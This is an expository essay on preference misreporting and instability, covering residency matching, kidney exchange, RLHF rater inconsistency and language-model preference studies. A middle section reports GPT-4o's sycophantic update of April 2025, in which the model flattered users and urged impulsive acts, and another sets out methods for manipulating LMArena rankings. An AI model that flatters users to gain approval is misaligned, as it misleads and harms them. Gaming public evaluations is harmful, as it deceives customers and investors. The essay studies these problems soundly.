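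In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones asked graduating students at 23 medical schools about the lists they had submitted to the residency match. 17% said that their list wasn't truthful, and 5% said that they had misreported for strategic reasons.

One explanation is that applicants misunderstand the match. An applicant may think that it works like Boston's old rule and that aiming high will waste her first choice. Alvin Roth, one of the economists who advised Boston, suggests in *incentive compatibility is not enough* (2020) that the Israeli applicants misreported "perhaps out of confusion". Another explanation is that applicants distrust the match. An applicant may have heard that honesty is safe but suspect that the programmes will see her list and hold a request for money against her.

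Or she may expect rejection. If she has no chance of funding, it doesn't matter where she ranks the funded place, and leaving it out may spare her a disappointment. If the funding is worth $10,000, leaving it out costs her $10 on average when her chance of getting it is 0.1%, and $500 when her chance is 5%. Rees-Jones found strategic misreporting more common among students with weaker grades and in more competitive specialties, as this explanation predicts. But students with weaker grades may also understand the rule less well, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

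It matters which explanation is right. Better instructions might reduce misunderstanding, although detailed information about incentives made answers worse in experiments by Danz and colleagues. Better instructions also wouldn't help people who don't believe them. If only people with no chance misreport, their misreports do little harm to the match but still mislead anyone who uses the lists to learn what applicants want.

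### Making honesty obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that some strategyproof rules are easier to recognize as strategyproof than others. Under an obviously strategyproof rule, whenever a person could depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome she can get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she can get by departing. She can check this without working out what everyone else might do.

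Deferred acceptance fails this test. Suppose Omar's parents don't know the other families' lists. If they honestly put Birch first and Cedar second, Mia might take Birch and Noah might take Cedar, which would leave Omar at Ash. If they put Cedar first, he might get Cedar. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse than the best result of lying. Honesty still does at least as well as lying for any given set of other lists, but his parents would have to compare the two case by case to see that.

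If the children instead came in one at a time and picked from the places that were left, Omar would take the one he liked best. This partly deals with all three explanations, because he has little to misunderstand, can see which places are left, and can't be rejected by a school that is still open. Li's experimental subjects made fewer mistakes under obviously strategyproof rules. But picking in turn ignores the schools' separate priorities, and for people who need ten courses it is the dictatorship that did so badly in the Harvard simulations.

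The rates of misreporting above are all incomplete because some misreports look honest. Examples include the lists of an applicant who ranks her second-favourite programme first and a Boston family that wants the Lyndon but never tries for it. From the lists alone, researchers can prove a misreport only when no plausible preference would explain it. Otherwise they need other evidence of people's true preferences, such as a poll or a task with known payoffs, and must assume that people were honest in the poll or behave in the task as they do in life.

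### Hospitals that keep patients back

Someone who needs a kidney may have a relative who is willing to donate but isn't a match. Two such pairs can swap donors, and national exchanges look for swaps across hospitals. Hospitals report patients to the exchange, and they can leave some out without saying anything false.

Suppose hospital A has two patient-donor pairs that could swap with each other. The first could also swap with a pair at hospital B, and the second with a pair at hospital C. If all four pairs join an exchange, four patients get kidneys, but if hospital A does its own swap, only two do. Hospital A's two patients get kidneys either way, so it has no reason to enter them in the exchange if joining takes staff time or if it fears the exchange might leave one of them out.

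Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, found that hospitals arrange most exchange transplants themselves. In a summary for the policy website VoxEU, they add that hospitals enrol only a fraction of their patients with the national exchanges, and many enrol none. By 2014, the exchanges accounted for about 400 transplants a year. Nobody has tried fixing the market's failures, so Agarwal and colleagues used a model fitted to the records to estimate that doing so would increase transplants by 30–63%.

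They trace the loss to two causes. Hospitals consider only part of an exchange's value to their patients, and the exchanges don't reward hospitals well for the pairs they submit. An exchange could, for example, give a hospital that contributes an easily matched pair a better chance for its hard cases later. A rule that made honest reporting the best choice for patients wouldn't help, because patients don't decide whether to enrol.

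The withholding shows up in the records because the hospitals went on to do the transplants. If they had turned the patients away, the withholding would have been much harder to detect.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Feedback can go wrong even when nobody misreports. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

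OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. It doesn't say by how much, and it reports no test with only the thumbs data removed.

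The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured, among other things, how often they clicked thumbs-up. The users seemed to like it. If a model has learned to please people who click, it should get more clicks whether or not it has become more useful. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

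A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may be honest about how it made her feel. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT's real users had rewarded agreement in much the same way as the simulated users of Williams and colleagues.

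On 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let some volunteers try updates early, and to block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when user tests look good. It made these promises within days of the withdrawal, too early for its account to include evidence of whether they worked. Sycophancy has persisted elsewhere. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's finding that its Claude models behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These two topics were the exceptions in Anthropic's study of people who asked for personal guidance.

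### Votes on public rankings

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, write their own prompts and vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The site combines the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula that RLHF uses. Companies advertise their models' rankings, and customers and investors follow them, so companies and their supporters have good reason to cheat.

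Since the formula in effect ranks models by Borda count, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, expected the rankings to have that rule's weaknesses. They took about 100,000 past votes on 55 models, added votes or models, and recalculated the ranking. They limited the added votes to 10,000 and the added models to ten:

| Manipulation | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|
| Vote to help one model, including in contests between its rivals | 20 places |
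| Enter copies of a model that the favoured one beats easily | 15 places |
| Ask for things that the favoured model does well | 15 places |
| Enter copies and choose prompts | 45 places |

Entering copies of a model can change the ranking because a model's score depends on which opponents it faces. Suppose model A wins 40% of its contests with B and 75% with C, while B wins 60% against each of the others. If the models meet equally often, A averages 57.5% and B averages 60%. If someone enters an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 63.3% and B's stays at 60%, so A overtakes B even though nobody's preferences have changed.

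These are the largest rises among 55 models. Copies typically moved a model by one to seven places, and only nine models rose by more than ten places with copies and chosen prompts together. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try this on the live site, for ethical reasons. The site's main text ranking has over 5 million votes, and they found that the effort needed to raise a model grows roughly in line with the number of votes. A rise of two or three places took under 2,000 votes in their data, so it might take up to 100,000 on the main ranking. But some of the site's specialised rankings are about as small as their dataset.

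To vote strategically, a person also has to work out which model wrote which reply. Fleisig and colleagues identified models with public weights over 80% of the time by checking which one was most likely to have produced the text. They identified closed models only 40–50% of the time. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) had already shown in an offline simulation that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers, who were adding logins and tests to keep out bots, to make such attacks harder.

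Companies can also improve their rankings without manipulating the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose which scores to publish. If ten versions are equally good and luck moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena has disputed parts of this critique.

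Fleisig and colleagues suggest discouraging copies by giving less weight to wins by models that do badly overall. Two Pacific island states offer a rough precedent. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru gives voters' lower choices much less weight, and both strategies seem to work far less well there. In the model rankings, this kind of weighting cut the largest rise from copies from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

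Manipulation through the choice of prompts is harder to stop. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th by adding contests in Hungarian. A site could give each language a fixed weight, but a manipulator could then choose prompts by subject or difficulty. Looking for false votes wouldn't catch this, because someone can ask every question in Hungarian and still vote for the reply she prefers.

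## Surveys and repeated questioning

Someone may honestly vote for one of two chatbots' replies today and prefer the other next week. A learner that asks her only once will then mistake a passing answer for a lasting preference, and a rule that rewards honesty won't help. Researchers can check whether answers change by asking again. Much of this work concerns moral questions, because some researchers want to turn survey answers into rules for machines.

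The best-known of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asks whom it should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had collected about 40 million decisions. That year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way for cars to use these decisions. Their system fits a model to each visitor's choices, then resolves a new dilemma by treating the models' predictions as votes.

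Pooling the answers can hide sharp disagreement. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that human answers from the Moral Machine fit a mixture of three rankings. The first accounts for 59% of the choices and favors children and pregnant women. The second accounts for 26% and favors doctors and executives over them, and the third accounts for the remaining 15%. The analysis doesn't show whether different people hold these rankings or some people switch between them.

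Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) used a survey to adjust a kidney exchange. They asked people to choose between hypothetical patients and turned the choices into a weight for each kind of patient. Their algorithm still arranges as many transplants as it can. When several sets of swaps tie for the most transplants, it picks the one with the highest total weight, so a few people's survey answers could decide who gets a kidney.

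### The same question in ten sessions

Surveys like these almost always question each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) instead questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks, asking which of two patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 questions. Most of the cases were new, but six appeared in every session, disguised by reordering the patients and their features.

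Study One recruited 30 people and described patients by years of life gained, children, past drinking and past crimes. Study Two recruited 82 people and used five features: years gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. It also repeated each of the six cases twice per session. Many people dropped out, so the results come from the 19 people in Study One and the 52 in Study Two who answered at least 300 questions.

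Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a case that match her more common answer. These are the results for Study Two:

| Repeated case | People's answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy cases | Over 99% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Contested case 1 | 63% | 85.8% |
| Contested case 2 | 53% | 86.4% |
| Contested case 3 | 72% | 87.9% |

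In the first contested case, one patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants. The other would gain 20 years and had one dependant, but had waited two years longer and could work 30 hours a week instead of 10. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six cases.

Boerstler and colleagues say in their abstract that people changed their answers to contested cases about 10–18% of the time, though their tables show 10–14%. Even these figures understate how often people would contradict themselves in a simple retest. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions. Random answers would also seem fairly stable, because stability is the share of a person's answers that match her most common one. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

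Haste doesn't seem to be why people departed from their usual choice. In all three contested cases, they took longer over those answers, with a median of eight seconds compared with six. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, because the patients in one of the easy cases differed on all five features.

The closeness of the choice explains more of the instability. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, and used the weights to score both patients in each case. People's answers were less stable when the two scores were close, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across the contested cases. This is partly circular, because the weights came from all of a person's answers, and giving different answers to the same case pulls its two scores together.

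### Models fitted to a single session

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for an imaginary person who always followed one fixed rule, such as favouring whoever had waited longer and looking at other features only to break ties:

| Models compared | Agreement, Study One | Agreement, Study Two |
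|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Imaginary person with a fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Models fitted to different sessions with the same person therefore disagreed on about one choice in five. More than half of that disagreement arises even for the imaginary person, because 60 answers are too few to determine a rule precisely. The remaining seven to nine percentage points are evidence that real people changed how they decided, though some of that may be fitting error if real people's rules are harder to learn than the imaginary person's.

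People agreed with themselves only about six points more than with strangers, but a fair comparison would probably show a larger gap. The models used to compare different people were based on all of each person's sessions, so they had less random error than the models used to compare people with themselves.

### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with eight features and many more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time. This time the weights came only from cases that did not repeat, which removes the circularity. Answers to close cases were still less stable.

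The instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues sorted participants by how stable their answers were and how stable the models of their separate sessions were. A personal model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In the unstable group, errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. Noise alone would not have made errors grow, so some of these people's preferences were probably drifting.

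Other participants changed in a more orderly way, relying more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they believed, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. An assistant should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier answers in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need people's reasons as well as their choices. However, asking for reasons can itself change people's answers. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked them why.

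### When the question shapes the answer

People can answer differently when the same options are worded differently, which is called a framing effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. When a programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one in three chance of saving everyone. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it over the same gamble.

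The preferences people report can also depend on how they are asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one very likely to win a small sum and the other less likely to win a larger one. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73% of participants priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. Because of such preference reversals, asking people for prices, as in the VCG rule, could produce the opposite ranking from asking them for comparisons, as in RLHF.

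Different groups can also read the same question differently. Gary King and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party and China had no such elections. Respondents also rated the same fictional people on the same scale. The two groups used the scale differently, and correcting for this reversed the order of the countries. Asking the same people again would not have exposed this difference, because each group could have used the scale its own way every time.

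### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers who train chatbots on human ratings have neglected six decades of such findings. They divide raters' responses into four kinds and looked for them in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' replies. They took 44 cases in which someone had given an identical reply to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale:

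| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | One rater gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about a celebrity as a role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | 4 |
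| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers when asked again. The table doesn't show how common each kind is overall, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases that were inconsistent. The labels also depend on their judgement. For example, they counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they could think of no plausible reason to care about it.

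The proposed checks are to repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, and compare answers to related questions. Most datasets of human feedback allow none of these, since raters seldom see the same item twice. None of the checks would detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative".

To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate the controls while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first version averaged 79.6 across all raters and the second 64.7. This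 gap between the averages is more worrying for a developer than one person's erratic scores, because adding more raters wouldn't remove it.

### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might drop raters who seem inconsistent. To test the effect of this, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then divided how much a person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and counted a low ratio as consistent.

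The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap in their abstract as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they simulate panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different majority verdict on 17 prompts than panels drawn from all raters, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. The verdicts of small panels clearly depend on who sits on them. It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better, and the study did not test whether filtering improves a trained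 model.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. A careful rater who gives a mild story about animal cruelty 30 and a graphic one 90 will look inconsistent, while someone who gives both 100 will look reliable. This may partly explain why consistent raters appear stricter. Removing inconsistent raters would then exclude more lenient raters as well as careless ones. If raters knew about the filter, someone who wanted a stricter chatbot could gain influence by giving every prompt in a serious theme the maximum score.

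Screening people in advance wouldn't work well either, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues add that the ratio varies smoothly across people, so the problem isn't confined to a few bad raters.

### Raters under strain

Working conditions could bias many raters' judgments in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who spend their days reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They have no data on this yet, and argue from reports of stress among content moderators, who often work under similar arrangements.

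Their paper explains why having many raters might not solve the problem. Suppose 20% of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting reply. The overall preference for that reply rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points, however many ratings the company collects.

Training can then magnify the shift. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, they now prefer the comforting reply in 53% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.12 higher than the other reply. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that initially gave the two replies equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time.

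Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to audit models for this pattern with 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. A chatbot trained on strained raters' judgements should be unusually quick to comfort and slow to advise, but only on the distressing prompts. A company could also want its chatbot to behave that way, so finding the pattern wouldn't identify the cause. Identifying it would require either records of what raters read before each judgement, which companies don't publish, or an experiment that varied the raters' working conditions.

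### Weak preferences and averages

Many researchers would reply that variable answers are useful. Someone who picks A over B three times out of four may have a weak preference for A, and the Boltzmann formula converts that rate into a difference in utility. A person who always gave the same answer would reveal only which option she liked better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable.

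Boerstler and colleagues consider a similar explanation for their results. A person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days and still have a stable way of deciding. The patients do care who is chosen, however, so a hospital might want a system that recognises a tie and settles it by a fair rule, such as a lottery.

Averaging also works well for some purposes even when individuals waver a lot. In the second contested case, 53% of answers favoured one patient. With 52 people answering about 20 times each, wavering adds only about one percentage point of error to that figure, while the small number of people adds about five. A survey of public opinion would therefore improve more by recruiting new people than by questioning the same people again, but an assistant that serves one person can't average over others.

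The reply holds when a person's answers vary independently around a fixed set of utilities. It fails when something affects many answers at once, such as the wording or a shared source of stress. It can also fail when a person has several rankings. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) distinguishes errors in answering from utilities that depend on the person's state. Suppose someone ranks three meals A > B > C when she is hungry, B > C > A when she is tired and C > A > B when she is ill, and is in each state a third of the time. She then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. No single set of utilities fits those rates, though she is consistent in each state.

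Repeated choices can reveal this. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds for any single set of utilities with the same independent noise on every option. The meal choices violate it, because A beats C only a third of the time. To apply the rule, a learner needs to ask about the same pairs many times, and few people would put up with that.

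### Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

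Later studies of newer models also found coherent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted about 94% of held-out choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to start on whichever task they picked, so that their choices had consequences. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't welcome. More capable models again had fewer preference cycles.

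Critics argue that the question format creates much of this order. Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose between two options. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), models ranked countries when the scale had no neutral point, but adding one removed most of the differences between them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended, and the models gave one of those answers to between 48% and 100% of the questions about their stated preferences. Neutral answers don't prove indifference, though, since developers may have trained the models not to take sides.

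Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, presented eight models with the same 15 outcomes in five formats. The outcomes concerned the models themselves, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Some formats required a choice, while others measured the point at which a model would stop collecting points to avoid an outcome, or elicited an exchange rate. Hung found that 87.6% of the variation in preferences between models depended on the format. The figure was below 36.5% in 95% of simulations with no format effect. Hung estimates that a reliable profile of a model would require about 38 formats.

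This is strong evidence against relying heavily on a single format, but it comes from a narrow test. Three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. The formats also measure somewhat different things, and Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's choices also disagree with the prices they give. Mazeika and colleagues used a much wider range of outcomes, which may have made a stable ranking easier to find.

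Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain a model's choices even within one format. They asked seven models about moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Nearly all the models' answers violated strong stochastic transitivity more than chance would explain, even after controls for the wording and order of the options. For example, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking.

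These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. There is no cycle, and one ranking predicts the usual choice in every pair, but the rule requires the last figure to be at least 90%. The statistical model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can also break the rule, because it allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. A model's choices can therefore be predictable without coming from one ranking with uniform noise.

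A model whose answers fit several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings when the questions were about city populations, which are matters of fact. One model's answers fitted a mixture in which Denver ranked 41st of 50 cities in the main ranking and 3rd in some others. They call this structured confusion, and some of the disagreement on moral questions could have a similar cause.

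Comparisons of models' stated preferences with their behaviour give mixed evidence. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), some models' stated preferences matched what they did, but no model's self-reports stayed stable when the researchers changed the prompt without changing its meaning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that utilities that predict a model's choices well may do little to motivate its behaviour.

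Unstable answers from language models can also distort what a system learns about people. Some systems have a language model read a person's description of what she wants and turn it into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that such numbers don't fit any single stable utility function, even after averaging. A person with steady tastes could therefore look inconsistent because of the model interpreting her description.
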